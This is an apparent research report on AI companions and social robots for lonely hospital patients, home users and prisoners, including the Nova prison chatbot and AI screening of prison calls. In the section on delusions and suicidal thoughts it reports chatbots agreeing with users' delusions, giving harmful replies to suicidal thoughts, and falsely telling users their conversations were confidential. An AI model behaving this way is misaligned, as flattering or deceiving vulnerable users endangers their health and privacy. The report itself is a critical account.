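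Children who met the robot reported more positive feelings than those who met the plush bear. According to Boston Children's Hospital's *'Huggable,' a social robot for kids, eases hospital stress*, 93% called the robot fun, compared with 75% for the bear. The groups were so small that this gap amounts to two or three children. The researchers also excluded five of the 18 children assigned to the robot from the analysis because of technical faults, problems with the wrist sensors or fear of the robot. If frightened children are missing, the 93% is too high. The sensors recorded no significant difference in signs of stress between the groups.

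Children spent the most time with the robot and talked to it the most, and their families joined in more. The comparison with the tablet is fairer than the one with the plush bear, because the robot and tablet groups both had a hidden specialist as well as one at the bedside. The extra specialist may partly explain the robot's advantage over the plush bear. Jeong and colleagues argue that staff behaviour did not bias the results, because the number of remarks from the bear and the bedside specialist did not differ significantly between groups. But a second specialist can make a session livelier without adding many remarks.

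Some patients were too ill to benefit much. The researchers left 17 of the 48 children with usable video out of the movement analysis because they were too tired to move. Among the rest, movement in the robot group rose from 0.07 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, but that group started well below the others and finished only slightly above them. The specialists thought the plush bear suited extremely tired children better because it required less of them.

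Each child had only one session. Jeong and colleagues report an average length of about 30 minutes, but Jeong's 2017 thesis on the same trial, *The Impact of Social Robots on Young Patients' Socio-emotional Well-being*, gives 5 to 20 minutes for most sessions. The researchers measured mood, anxiety and pain, but not loneliness. In MIT News' *Social robots can benefit hospitalized children*, Kevin Hommel, a psychologist who did not work on the trial, asked whether children would lose interest in such robots over time, which a single session cannot show for a child who spends three months on a ward.

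### Robin and its remote operators

Robin is a four-foot robot on wheels with a cartoon face and a child's voice, made by Expper Technologies. The children's hospital at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested it from October 2020 to April 2021, when the pandemic restricted visits. Child life specialists made hour-long remote visits, either through Robin or by video chat on a tablet. When they used Robin, they played it as a naive visitor from another planet, so the children could teach it songs and dance moves. In *Improving children’s hospital experiences using a social robot* (Henderson, 2021), Justin Wagner, the study's senior author, says that patients rarely get to be the expert in hospital.

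Human specialists spoke in both groups, so the study compared two ways of delivering human attention. UCLA Health's *A visit from a social robot improves hospitalized children’s outlook* gives these changes in the children's feelings:

| Who reported | Feelings | After Robin | After tablet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | Positive | Up 29% | Down 43% |
| Children | Negative | Down 33% | Down 33% |
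| Parents | Positive | No change | Up 16% |
| Parents | Negative | Down 75% | No change |

The children and their parents disagreed about what Robin had improved. An hour with a trained specialist on a tablet is also unlikely to have cut children's positive feelings by 43%. UCLA Health does not say how many children took part, but a small sample could easily produce swings that large.

Wagner also said that Robin let specialists reach children who were under strict infection control measures. The robot probably gave those children more human contact, because someone they could not otherwise see was talking to them through it.

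Robin has since become more automated. In September 2025 it worked in 30 American hospitals and nursing homes and was about 30% autonomous, with remote operators controlling the rest (Golden, 2025, *Hospitals are leaning on an AI-powered therapy robot*). It is unclear whether the 30% referred to time, sentences or movements. By August 2026, co-founder Davit Martirosyan was telling Wessling that AI could handle most situations, with operators available for the rest (Wessling, 2026, *How Robin, the robotic companion, keeps patients calm during hospital visits*). The UCLA results came from specialists speaking through Robin, so they are poor evidence for a version in which software does most of the talking.

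A patient may not know whether Robin's software or a human operator is responding to them. Luca, a six-year-old with leukaemia in Massachusetts, lit up when Robin greeted him by name a few days after their first meeting. His mother told Golden that it was special "because she remembered him". The memory could have come from the software, an operator or hospital staff, who can give Robin details about patients.

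### Other hospital robots

Alberta Children's Hospital in Canada introduced four small humanoid robots called MEDi in 2014 and has used them during short and long admissions. Specialists can type replies for the robot to speak, according to *Perspectives of Child Life Specialists*. Years of use suggest that staff find the robots worthwhile, but provide little evidence about whether one patient would tire of them, because new children keep arriving.

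*The pilot study of group robot intervention on pediatric inpatients* (Tanaka, Makino and colleagues, 2021) observed 127 chronically ill children in a Tokyo hospital during group sessions with the robot dog aibo. About two-thirds of the children's expressions were positive, and about a quarter were negative or inappropriate.

*Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot* compared conversations with a robot in one hospital's geriatric unit before and after researchers added a language model. Different patients took part in each phase, which makes the model's effect hard to isolate. The conversations were also short and practical, so the study cannot show whether the robot was good company during a long stay.

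### Five psychiatric patients over 18 months

The five Japanese women who kept RoBoHoN, a small talking robot, at home for 18 months were outpatients, and Nagata and colleagues did not follow them from a hospital bed. But many studies of companion robots exclude people with psychosis or cognitive impairment. The women's scores and circumstances changed in different ways:

| Age and condition | Loneliness (20 to 80), start and end | Depression (0 to 15), start and end | Other changes |
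|---|---|---|---|
| 87, late-onset psychosis | 51, 48 | 6, 11 | Kidney disease worsened |
| 85, Parkinson's disease with mild cognitive impairment | 39, 35 | 1, 4 | Tension with people at a day centre |
| 90, mild cognitive impairment with Lewy bodies | 45, 33 | 2, 2 | None reported |
| 85, late-onset psychosis | 47, 45 | 2, 3 | Psychiatric symptoms rose at the final assessment |
| 86, mild cognitive impairment from Alzheimer's disease | 34, 26 | 1, 0 | More day care and family visits |

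Clinicians attributed the first woman's rising depression to her kidney disease. That is plausible, but by the same reasoning, the improvements in other patients may have had causes other than the robot. The 86-year-old, for example, became less lonely while she was seeing more of her family. Nagata and colleagues accept that they cannot attribute any of these changes to the robot alone. They describe the fourth woman's scores as stable, although her score for psychiatric symptoms rose from 31 to 39 on a scale from 18 to 126.

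After about a year, the researchers replaced their customised robots with the standard commercial model. The new robot looked the same, but its count of days since first use had reset, which confused one of the women with psychosis. She had grown fond of the old one and had once put a cooling pack beside it after it mentioned the heat.

The other woman with psychosis believed that an imaginary animal was persecuting her. When the robot answered badly or stopped speaking, she sometimes blamed the animal for interfering. Neither woman's delusions came to focus on the robot itself, which is mildly reassuring.

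The woman with Parkinson's disease, who had hallucinations, sometimes felt that the robot was watching her. She was partly right, because the customised version allowed remote monitoring and both versions sent speech to outside companies for processing. The researchers had explained this in the consent materials, but a doctor who didn't know how the robot worked might have mistaken her concern for a symptom.

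Five cases with no comparison group are too little evidence to tell how often such problems occur or whether the robot relieves loneliness. But they show that people with these conditions can use a robot for 18 months with little help, and four of the five wanted to keep it. The cases also reveal specific problems that designers can fix. For example, designers should preserve the day counter when replacing a robot, because losing the count confused one patient.

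### Patients' worries about language-model robots

A language model could make a robot less repetitive, but repetition is only one of the complaints. Zhang and Qin describe interviews with 17 older people in London and eight outpatients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka about a companion robot that uses a language model. People in both cities valued the possibility of companionship but worried about slow replies, awkward turn-taking, shallow conversation, privacy, control of their data, access to the robot and the loss of human contact.

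Delays may be particularly hard on someone with memory problems, who could lose track of the conversation or assume that the robot had not heard. Engineers can shorten the delays, as the developers of the GPT-4o robot did, but a faster robot could still replace a visitor or send private remarks to a company.

### The gap between hospital and home

Loneliness can worsen after discharge, because ward routine and daily contact with staff stop while the patient may still be too weak to go out. A companion the patient already knew from hospital might help in the first weeks at home. Huggable's developers hope that children will eventually take a robot home with them.

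Zhang and Qin looked for research on the move from hospital to home and included 32 studies of technology for older people, published between 2020 and 2026. The studies of loneliness mostly involved people already settled at home or in long-term care. Studies of hospital discharge measured outcomes such as readmission, frailty and recovery, but rarely loneliness. None tested generative AI throughout a patient's move from hospital to home. The four-week study of a telephone companion came close because it included people receiving care after a hospital stay, but it did not follow them home.

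The review covered only English-language research on people aged 60 and over, so its findings don't apply to children or younger adults. For older patients, the review means that any claim about AI companions after a long hospital stay currently relies on results from people in other circumstances. A patient who is lonely because of exhaustion or fear of falling may need physiotherapy more than conversation.

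### Delusions and suicidal thoughts

A chatbot can harm a psychiatric patient by agreeing with them. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a journal of psychiatry and law, argues that companies train general-purpose chatbots partly to keep users engaged, which favours replies users want to hear over safe or correct ones. The editorial cites Stanford researchers who found that popular language models agreed with delusions and gave harmful responses to suicidal thoughts. If the woman in Japan had told such a model about the animal, its sympathetic questions might have strengthened her belief.

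A chatbot can also miss a warning sign. A patient might tell a robot about suicidal thoughts they have hidden from the nurses. A remote operator who heard this could alert the ward, but as software takes over more of Robin's conversation, fewer people will be listening. Hospitals would then depend on the software to recognise the danger and on crisis procedures to bring someone to the bedside.

The editorial's examples of harm come mainly from consumer products, and it does not estimate how common such harm is. It acknowledges that some therapy chatbots help people. In a 2025 trial, Dartmouth College's Therabot reduced depressive symptoms more in its users than they fell in people on a waiting list. Some therapy chatbots are designed with help from clinicians and direct users in crisis to emergency help. A hospital that wants a chatbot for psychiatric patients would do better to start with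 one of these than with a general companion chatbot.

### Conversation as a medical record

According to the editorial, consumer chatbots have told users that their conversations were confidential when privacy policies allowed the companies to use and share the data. Expper says it collects data from Robin's interactions in compliance with HIPAA, the American law that protects health information. That law limits who outside the hospital can see a patient's information, but it generally lets the people treating the patient use it, and the patient may want to keep something from them.

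Developers want these robots to report more. Expper is working on a version of Robin that would measure vital signs and send them to the medical team. Huggable's developers imagine a robot at home that would alert clinicians if a child was doing badly, so that they could act before the next appointment.

A passing remark may be treated as evidence about a patient's health. Speech recognition can transcribe a sentence wrongly, and a doctor who reads a joke weeks later may mistake it for a symptom. On a locked psychiatric ward, staff help decide when a patient can leave, so a patient who knows that the robot reports to them has even more reason than CareCall's users to say only that they feel fine.

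## Nova, a chatbot reached from Missouri prisons

Most American prisons keep prisoners off the internet, so they cannot open a chatbot directly. They can reach Nova through the phone and messaging systems that prisons already provide. A prisoner's son built it using a language model, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from him and from two prisoners who tried it.

### From one man's tablet to a company

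CJ Jones, a technology analyst, was a year old when his father, Charles Jones Sr., went to prison. They stayed close mainly by phone. When Jones was an adult, his father often called to ask him to look things up, such as the progress of a bill in the legislature. At first Jones searched Google and cited his sources. Later he pasted his father's questions straight into ChatGPT and realised that he was "just a pipe", as he recalls in The Marshall Project's *My Dad Is in Prison. Here's Why I Built an AI Chatbot*.

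Missouri's prison tablets come from Securus, one of the largest American prison communications companies. The tablets have no internet access, but prisoners can use them to exchange messages with people outside. Jones set up a system that let his father add Nova as a contact, as he might add a relative. Software passed each message to a language model and sent back the answer.

Jones's father first tried Nova in 2024 and took a while to get used to it. He had been in prison since about 1999 and wondered whether he had to say please and thank you. Jones encouraged him to start with things people outside no longer explain, such as what it means to "Google" something. Jones also designed Nova for people who cannot see search results. If someone asks about an old Corvette and the search finds a photograph, Nova describes the car, as Jones used to do over the phone.

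Charles Jones Sr. told his friends about Nova, which has grown into a for-profit company called Beyond Bars AI. The company added a phone line in late 2025. It has also partnered with a non-profit, Collectively Changing Corrections, to promote Nova in Missouri's prisons.

### How a prisoner reaches Nova

Jeshua Noel, a writer held at Farmington Correctional Center, about an hour south of St Louis, first saw Nova advertised in the prison's law library. His account, which the Prison Journalism Project (2026) published, explains how the phone line works:

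1. The prisoner dials Nova's number on the prison's Securus phone system. Nova does not accept collect calls, so callers use their own phone minutes.
2. A voice menu asks for the caller's name, the state where they are in prison and their corrections number. Giving these details creates an account.
3. The caller can then talk to Nova or check how many minutes remain. Each account includes ten free minutes a month.

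Nova itself is free, but the phone call is not. Byron, a Missouri prisoner who tried the line in November 2025, wrote in *Missouri Prison Tech* (2025) that he paid the usual phone rate of five cents a minute, or 50 cents for ten minutes.

Someone outside can sponsor an account for $25 a month or $250 a year, which gives the prisoner 60 minutes of calls a month, unlimited messages and more personalised support. At Byron's phone rate, using all 60 minutes would cost another $3. The sponsor gets a family dashboard, though Noel does not explain what it shows. If it shows what the prisoner talks about, a man worried about his marriage may not want his wife to be the sponsor.

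Nova's free service allows ten minutes a month, which is better suited to answering questions than to keeping anyone company. New York's ElliQ users spent more than 20 minutes a day with their robots, according to the state. Even a sponsored Nova account allows only about two minutes of talking a day, although a prisoner could also send messages.

The loneliest prisoners may get the least from Nova. Sponsorship requires someone outside who can afford $25 a month, and prisoners in solitary confinement may rarely be able to use a phone. Byron had several friends willing to ask a chatbot his questions, but he pointed out that many prisoners have no one who could do this for them.

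### What Noel and Byron used it for

Noel began by asking how tall an average kangaroo is. Nova said four to five feet and added that the tallest on record stood seven feet. The voice, with its pauses and "ums", struck him as very natural. When he apologised for going quiet to take notes, Nova told him to write whatever he needed and said, "I'll be here."

His cellmate, who was about to go home, asked more practical questions about jobs in administrative services management and the cost of living and property market in Kansas City, where he was moving. Nova offered to help him write a résumé. He planned to call again the next month, if he was still in prison, to practise for a job interview. To Noel, Nova seemed a nearly perfect tool for someone in this position.

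Noel then called back about a personal problem. He often changes what he is saying as he watches the other person react, and sometimes ends up saying something quite different from what he meant. He found this hard to discuss in prison, where other people might repeat it on the yard. Nova warned him that he had five minutes left and offered a short or a long answer. He chose the long one. The advice, which included naming his feelings and questioning the beliefs behind his anxieties, was "generic but helpful". He valued talking the problem through without being judged, and wondered afterwards whether he had been looking for therapy after all.

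Privacy from other prisoners is a good reason to prefer a chatbot, and it matters more in a cell block than in a private flat. But the call goes through the prison's phone system, and American prisons routinely record calls, so staff may be able to hear what a prisoner tells Nova.

With two minutes left, Noel asked about bankruptcy. Many prisoners are in debt and cannot easily defend themselves in legal proceedings outside prison, and Noel describes himself as scared and confused about his own case. He rushed to explain it, and Nova had begun to answer when his ten minutes ran out and the call ended mid-sentence.

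A fixed monthly allowance suits these conversations poorly because it can cut off a caller who needs help urgently. A question about kangaroos can wait until next month, but a debtor may have a court deadline before then, and a cut-off would be more dangerous for a caller who had just mentioned wanting to die. Beyond Bars AI could reduce the danger by letting urgent calls run over, if the software recognised them and the caller still had phone credit.

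Byron most liked being able to use AI without a go-between. "Autonomy is a powerful thing," he wrote. His ten minutes passed quickly, and Nova gave him the information he wanted and ideas he hadn't thought of. He also imagined free AI therapy for prisoners, many of whom have undiagnosed mental illnesses. He thought a hardened convict who would never risk looking vulnerable in front of another person might open up to a machine. Noel's call gives this idea a little support, though Noel is a writer and probably more used to putting feelings into words than most prisoners are.

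### Fewer errands in a father's calls

Jones reports that Nova changed his father's calls. Before Nova, his father sometimes rang, asked him to look something up and then hung up. Jones had never lived with his father and disliked being treated as "a utility", so he would flinch a little when the phone rang. His father now asks Nova instead, so when Jones sees the prison's number, he knows that his father wants to talk to him. His father tells stories from his own life, and Jones asks what he was doing at the same age. They also discuss sport and business news, which his father can now follow for himself.

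The explanation is plausible because the errands had a clear substitute and the conversations did not. But it is one man's account of one relationship, and he sells the product. Jones is also now about the age at which his father entered prison, which could by itself have given them more to talk about. He does not say whether they now speak more or less often. A family that needed those errands as a reason to call could end up talking less.

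### What three accounts can establish

The accounts from Jones, Noel and Byron establish that prisoners can reach Nova and hold a useful conversation with it. Neither Noel nor Byron mentions having a stake in the company, and they agree on the main features of the service. Noel also reports that a call cut out during his most serious question, which is good evidence of a fault because he was a satisfied customer with little reason to invent it.

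The accounts contain almost no evidence about loneliness over time. Byron wrote about a single call and Noel about ten minutes in total, when Nova was new to both. Both chose to try it and, unusually for prisoners, write for readers outside. They could not report on people who disliked Nova, ran out of money or took bad advice. None of the three accounts includes the number of prisoners who use it.

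No outcome study of Nova seems to have appeared. *Computing on the Inside* (2026), a New Jersey State Policy Lab review of research and state policy, found little research on prison computing of any kind. A trial of Nova would not be hard to design. Beyond Bars AI could give a random half of the prisoners who volunteered 60 minutes a month with Nova and the others ten, then compare their loneliness after six months. If the volunteers agreed, the prison's phone records could also show whether they called their families more or less. Those records would be a more reliable measure of human contact than the one in the Tokyo trial, which relied on participants' memories.

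### Answers that arrive by post

Many prisoners get answers from AI without any special service. Friends mail them printouts of chatbot replies, according to the New York Times article *Even Without Internet Access, Prisoners Are Trying to Benefit From A.I* (2026). The results have included essays, business plans and at least one board game. This is slow because a follow-up question can take another exchange of letters, but it keeps a friend involved.

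Outmate AI sells a service closer to the original Nova. According to its *Ai email support for the incarcerated*, a family buys a package of replies or a monthly plan, and the prisoner writes to an AI email address through the prison's messaging system. With a package, each reply uses one credit, so a lonely person who wants to chat would use credits much faster than someone with a single well-prepared question.

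Pavel Vrublevsky, founder of the payments company ChronoPay, devised a Russian system that Life.ru's *ChatGPT за решёткой* (2026) calls a "paper internet". A Moscow court sentenced him to ten years in a penal colony in October 2025. To use the system, a prisoner writes a request by hand, and it enters an electronic mail service that works with the prison authorities. A bot reads the handwriting, uses ChatGPT to prepare an answer and sends it back through the same service.

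Prisoners can ask for legal information, reading lists, news, and updates and photographs from relatives' public social media accounts. A man might see his daughter's holiday pictures even if she never writes to him or doesn't want him to see them. The system does not carry out requests that do not pass the prison's censorship. This account comes from Vrublevsky's lawyer, who spoke to the state news agency TASS, and there are no figures on how many prisoners have used the system.

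### Legal papers drafted with AI

AI answers may matter most to prisoners in legal work, where mistakes can also do the most harm. In Filter's *AI Chatbots Bring Unexpected Business Boom to Jailhouse Lawyers* (2026), prisoners at South Central Correctional Facility in Tennessee describe a surge of interest. Jailhouse lawyers are prisoners who have taught themselves to draft court papers for others. One of them, whom Filter calls Brad, received AI-generated material from eight men in one week.

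Much of the demand comes from the cost of other help. A lawyer outside may charge $5,000 just to take a case, while jailhouse lawyers there usually charge $100 to $300 for a motion that needs no research and up to $1,000 for one that does. AI can do some of the research. One draft included an argument that the courts had miscalculated a man's sentence, and Brad checked it and found it sound. Another prisoner's mother used AI to find a case in which a court had reversed a conviction over faulty jury instructions much like those at her son's trial.

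The jailhouse lawyers told Filter that no court had yet rejected any of their AI-inspired motions, but the courts may not have ruled on many of them. Filter says it is too early to tell whether AI will get anyone back into court. Motions often fail for reasons a chatbot may not know about, such as a missed deadline.

Chatbots can also misread cases or invent them. Craig, another prisoner in the article, stresses that someone must check that every case is real, because the court will blame the prisoner and not the AI. The Filter article describes no invented case that reached a judge, so it cannot show how common such errors are. The arrangement in Tennessee seems sensible because AI supplies leads and an experienced person decides which to follow.

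Someone phoning Nova may have no such person to consult. They also have to write down case names as they hear them, although Missouri's tablets let prisoners look up the law. Jones warns that Nova can give false information and that nobody should rely on it for legal or medical advice. That warning should be at least as prominent as the advertisement in the law library.

### Chatbots that prisons offer themselves

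Some American prisons and jails offer chatbots directly. Some states' tablets include the therapy assistant, and a jail in Kentucky has tested ViaChat, a careers adviser made by Securus's main competitor, ViaPath. BriefGlance's *AI for a Second Chance* (2026), a summary of the company's announcement, describes software that asks about a prisoner's hobbies, education and past jobs and then suggests careers. The software is free for prisoners and the jail. Antonio Sadler, who helped design it and has been in prison himself, calls it an "AI companion".

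The jail, Laurel County Correctional Center, has 640 residents. After the launch in September 2025, ViaPath counted about 1,000 ViaChat sessions a day there. Sessions averaged eight minutes, according to BriefGlance's *ViaPath Launches AI Chatbot for Incarcerated Career Guidance* (2026). That is about twelve and a half minutes per resident per day, more than Nova's free allowance for a month. Price probably explains much of the difference, and people in a jail also have little else to do.

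Jamie Mosley, who heads the jail, said that ViaChat supported residents' emotional wellbeing and added nothing to his staff's workload. He is well placed to judge the workload, but the effect on wellbeing would have to be measured, and the company's figures cover only usage. ViaPath also has not shown that anyone found work through ViaChat.

ViaChat has no memory of earlier sessions, though ViaPath keeps logs of them. ViaPath presents the lack of memory as a safety feature, and it does limit how close a relationship a prisoner can form with the software. But users also have to explain their work history again each time, and experience with CareCall suggests that some will find this irritating.

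Official plans elsewhere give AI mainly to staff. *Digital inclusion belongs at the heart of prison modernisation* (2026), by Nigel Ironside of the Scottish Prison Service, describes a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant to see whether it improves productivity. Scottish prisoners, who already have phones and video visits, are getting a controlled self-service system in their cells, but Ironside does not mention a chatbot for them. South Korea's correctional service wants to use AI to detect warning signs of violence, self-harm and escape, its head told Jung (2026) in *Inside Korea's plan for AI-aided prisons*.

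An earlier American project included people under supervision, but only after their release. In 2023, researchers in Ohio won a federal grant to build a chatbot for parole officers and parolees, according to the University of Cincinnati's *UC-developed chatbot to help supervision officers, parolees* (2023). Other prison services may be testing chatbots with little publicity. The New Jersey State Policy Lab found it hard to tell from outside how individual American prisons use computers.

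### Missouri's change of tablet company

Nova depends on Securus's network, which Missouri may soon leave. *Why Missouri's Switch in Prison Tablet Companies Worries Users* (Scott, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the state was negotiating to replace Securus with ViaPath as its tablet supplier. A spokesperson expected most media except games to move to the new tablets but could not say for certain which items would.

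Prisoners have accumulated many files on these devices since 2018. Jessica Groza, who has been in prison for 24 years, told Scott that she had about 360 songs and 60 games. She most feared losing photographs of relatives who have died, including her father.

Other states' experience gives them reason to worry. California is moving in the opposite direction, from ViaPath to Securus, and *Tablets and Telephones*, its corrections department's guide to the change, warns that messages, photos and media will not transfer. In Idaho, the old tablets lost Wi-Fi once a prison had switched to ViaPath, although shared kiosks kept working for a while, according to the Idaho Department of Correction's *Resident Communications Updates*. Shebri Dillon, a prisoner in Virginia, called a sudden change of tablets there "traumatizing" in a message that The Appeal published.

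Neither Missouri nor Beyond Bars AI has said clearly what will happen to Nova. The phone line is more likely to survive than the messaging service. Nova identifies callers by name and corrections number, not by their tablet, and a different phone company could in principle connect calls to the same number if the prison allowed it. Missouri might also keep Securus for phone calls, since the negotiations concern tablets. Jones built the messaging service around Securus's system, so he would have to adapt it to ViaPath's, and prisoners could lose their old conversations even if he succeeded.

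ViaPath would also have a commercial reason to prefer its own chatbot. If it brought ViaChat to Missouri, prisoners might get far more time with AI at no charge than Nova gives them, which would help those looking for work. But ViaChat is a careers chatbot with no memory, so it would be a poor substitute for Nova for prisoners who used Nova to talk through personal problems.

Prisoners have little say over these contracts, as Roesner (2026) notes in a study of prison devices. The changes may benefit Beyond Bars AI more than its first users. If Nova works wherever Securus does, as Noel reports, California's switch could give the company access to a much larger prison system while it loses access to Missouri's. In the meantime, a Missouri family that pays $250 for a year's sponsorship risks losing part of that money unless the company keeps Nova running or gives refunds.

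## Monitoring of prison tablets and phones

Prisoners who confide in a chatbot usually have to use the prison's phone or tablet system, which lets staff check what prisoners say. The phone company records and stores each call. Software then transcribes the call and searches the transcript for signs of crime, self-harm or rule-breaking. An officer can review any flagged passage and send it to investigators. Written messages go through similar checks, and staff can hold or block them before they are delivered.

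Prisoners generally know that their calls are recorded. LEO Technologies, a Texas company that sells screening software called Verus, points out that an announcement warns both people on the line. But nobody can warn them how later software will use the recordings. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement wants to build voice profiles of detainees from archived calls, according to *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees* (Manríquez, 2026). The profiles would also cover people outside who answered the calls. In October 2026 the agency told potential suppliers that it had not yet specified how long it would keep the profiles.

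### Two companies and a federal contract

Securus and ViaPath control more than 80% of the market for prison communications technology, according to an estimate cited in *The System Will Choose Security Over Humanity Every Time* (Eiger, Migineishvili and colleagues, 2026). Prisoners and their families pay for the calls and messages, but the prison picks the supplier, so a prisoner who dislikes the terms cannot switch. States have other options. Feng (2026) told Vermont legislators on behalf of Ameelio, a smaller provider, that Iowa has used its low-cost video calls since 2021.

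Monitoring software used to be an optional extra. Many of the large phone companies now include it by default, according to The Marshall Project's *From Surveillance to Robot Guards* (2025), and Ohio has budgeted $1 million for software to transcribe and analyse every prisoner's calls. In February 2026 ViaPath Technologies (2026) launched an AI product that analyses prisoners' messages for "relationship and risk intelligence". It is unclear whether the company analyses the logs of ViaChat, its careers chatbot, in the same way.

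The federal prison system is expanding both access to tablets and monitoring. On 8 July 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a contract to make tablets available to everyone in its custody, more than 153,000 people according to ABC News' *Federal inmates could soon have their own tablets in prison* (2026). The tablets will carry messages, video services, coursework and health information. The announcement did not name the supplier, but Correctional News' *Federal Bureau of Prisons Awards Tablet Contract* identifies it as Securus. The contract lasts four years, with three optional one-year extensions, and sales of calls, music and other services to prisoners will fund it.

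The bureau's list of services does not include a companion chatbot, though the tablets would make one much easier to introduce. According to Correctional News' *Federal Bureau of Prisons Selects Leo Technologies for 5-Year, $106 Million Contract*, the bureau awarded LEO Technologies a five-year contract earlier in 2026, worth more than $106 million, to transcribe, translate and analyse prisoners' communications. The bureau's initial requirements covered electronic messages as well as calls, and included software that could score risk. One company may therefore carry a message from a federal prisoner's tablet and another may analyse it.

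### Verus in Suffolk County

The best-documented example of screening comes from the jail in Suffolk County, New York, an early test site for Verus. The software used Amazon's speech recognition to transcribe calls, then searched the transcripts for keywords. LEO also sends investigators to its customers' prisons to collect local slang for the search, according to ABA Journal's *Prisons and jails use artificial intelligence to monitor inmate phone calls*.

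Asher-Schapiro and Sherfinski obtained the county's records for *AI surveillance takes U.S. prisons by storm*. Between April 2019 and May 2020, the jail used Verus to monitor more than 2.5 million calls, which led to 96 "actionable intelligence reports", or about one for every 26,000 calls. (Eiger and colleagues date the pilot to 2021, but the county's documents show that it began in 2019.) Nearly all the monitored calls led to nothing, though that does not make the system a failure, since a single report might prevent a murder.

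Some of the searches had little to do with violence. Emails and contracts from eight states, including New York, show that Verus searched conversations for the Spanish word for lawyer. Such a search would tend to find people discussing their own defence. Suffolk officials searched for "mara", which can mean a gang or a group of friends. They also regularly circulated a list of prisoners suspected of wrongly claiming unemployment benefits.

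Verus also flagged a call in which a prisoner told his father that the jail was covering up a COVID-19 outbreak and talked about contacting the media. Nearly a dozen jail staff and LEO employees received a report on it. To help defend against lawsuits, officials in Calhoun County, Alabama, looked for calls in which prisoners praised the jail's cleanliness. Courts allow wide surveillance for safety and crime prevention, but these two searches seem to have served mainly to protect the jails' reputations.

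LEO once defended Verus as analyzing only the words in a call, not who was speaking. In July 2026 the company launched Verus Voice AI, which identifies speakers by voice. The company promises in its press release that qualified staff will review every finding, but Stan (2026) notes in *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers* that it also invites agencies on its product page to upload any voice sample and search all conversations for a match. A false match could affect a disciplinary investigation, a housing decision or a criminal referral, according to Biometric Update's *LEO Technologies extends prison surveillance from calls to voices, faces, and behavior*.

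### The security case

Prisons have good reasons to monitor calls. People in custody can use a phone to threaten a witness or arrange a drug delivery, and no prison has enough staff to listen to everything. Some monitoring also protects prisoners from one another. Calls are logged under a personal code. A stronger prisoner can force a weaker one to hand over that code, and voice identification could reveal that someone else is using it.

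Suicide prevention is the strongest argument for monitoring lonely prisoners. Thomson Reuters Foundation's *U.S. prisoner surveillance tech faces crackdown calls* (2022) reports that Kevin Catalina, the undersheriff who helped run Verus in Suffolk, credited it with preventing 86 suicides. That would be an extraordinary number for one county jail in under three years, so the figure probably counts people whom staff checked on after a worrying call. Most of them might have survived anyway. But even a few prevented suicides would matter, and a prisoner who tells a chatbot at night that they want to die may need someone in the building to know.

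The same software can also transcribe speech incorrectly. More than 50 rights groups objected to Verus in 2022, citing research that speech recognition makes far more errors with Black speakers, who are overrepresented in American prisons. Catalina said that his office reviewed its search terms every month and had never found a problem. That review could miss transcription errors, because even a suitable search term can match words that were transcribed incorrectly.

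### Training AI on prisoners' calls

Securus has built an AI model from years of prisoners' text messages, phone calls and video calls. The model had been in early use for about a year when Scripps News reported on it. Securus's president, Kevin Elder, told MIT Technology Review that the model could detect when crimes "are being thought about or contemplated".

Looking for contemplated crimes is much more ambitious than finding a keyword. A prisoner who says "I could kill him" about a cellmate is usually complaining, and the software has to distinguish such complaints from real plans. To judge whether it can, outsiders would need to know how many of the people it flags were really planning something.

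Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model From Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring* points out that prisoners know the phone company records their calls but probably don't know that it may train AI on the recordings. Bianca Tylek, who runs the prisoners' rights group Worth Rises, objected that Securus was charging people for calls while collecting their data. Chatbot calls over the same network could also become training data unless the contract forbids it.

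### What former prisoners said about their tablets

Eiger and colleagues at the University of Washington studied how this monitoring affects the people subject to it. They held four focus groups and five interviews with 17 people, including 12 who had been in prison and five relatives of current or former prisoners. All of them said that censorship was widespread, and one relative said that "everything is monitored."

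Participants also found the rules hard to predict. One man said that he and another participant could send the same image to two people, and one copy would arrive that day while staff rejected the other. He also said that his spouse used to send photographs of his legal work for him to edit, until an officer rejected them for containing too much text to review. Staff blocked another woman's email to her husband as obscene, though she remembered only asking him to call at a certain time.

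Mistakes like these cost money. Prisoners pay for a message even if staff block it, Yael Eiger explained in UW News' *Why the technology used by incarcerated people is 'inefficient, unusable, frustrating'* (2026). One participant said a message cost 50 cents when prison jobs paid 18 to 21 cents an hour, so each message took more than two hours' wages.

Uncertainty about monitoring made some people censor themselves. One former prisoner could not tell whether an unanswered email had gone out, was stuck in the mailroom or had led staff to start watching. Even after release, this person hesitated over ordinary internet searches and was afraid to join social media in case it was forbidden.

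Participants were still grateful for what they had. One called this "technology Stockholm syndrome", after the attachment that some hostages form to their captors. Another said you had to consider yourself lucky when a phone call worked for a full 20 minutes. Such gratitude could easily distort a survey of people who use chatbots in prison, because those who expect very little may rate a poor service highly.

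The study is small and covers only prisons in the Puget Sound region of Washington State. Its participants had used only products from Securus and JPay, which Securus bought in 2015. The researchers recruited through advocacy organisations and participants' own contacts, so people with grievances may be overrepresented. They left out current prisoners to avoid putting them at risk, and did not interview prison staff, who might have explained some of the refusals. The study shows that surveillance can make people hold back, but not how many do so. It did not cover chatbots, so it does not show whether people would be as careful with a machine.

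### Why a chatbot raises the stakes

When a prisoner phones his sister, both of them hear the announcement that the call is recorded. If he starts to describe a fight, she may tell him not to discuss it on the phone. A companion chatbot is more likely to ask how the fight made him feel, unless its developers have trained it to be careful. CareCall's users in South Korea talked more about their health when the software remembered what they had said, and a similar memory could lead a prisoner to talk about guilt, anger or drug use.

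Prisoners can also feel they have privacy when other prisoners can't hear them, as one man did when he discussed a personal problem with Nova. Some companies want chatbots to replace staff in some conversations with prisoners. At a trade show, Eiger photographed AIDA, a booth where prisoners talk to an AI chatbot instead of a caseworker. Software can keep every word of these conversations, including details a caseworker would leave out of their notes.

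The most immediate risk is prison discipline. A prisoner who admits to using a smuggled phone could be punished, and officials in New York have used Verus to find such phones. A prisoner who speaks honestly about despair may also be put on suicide watch, which in many prisons means a bare cell under observation. This may save the person's life but can leave them more isolated than before.

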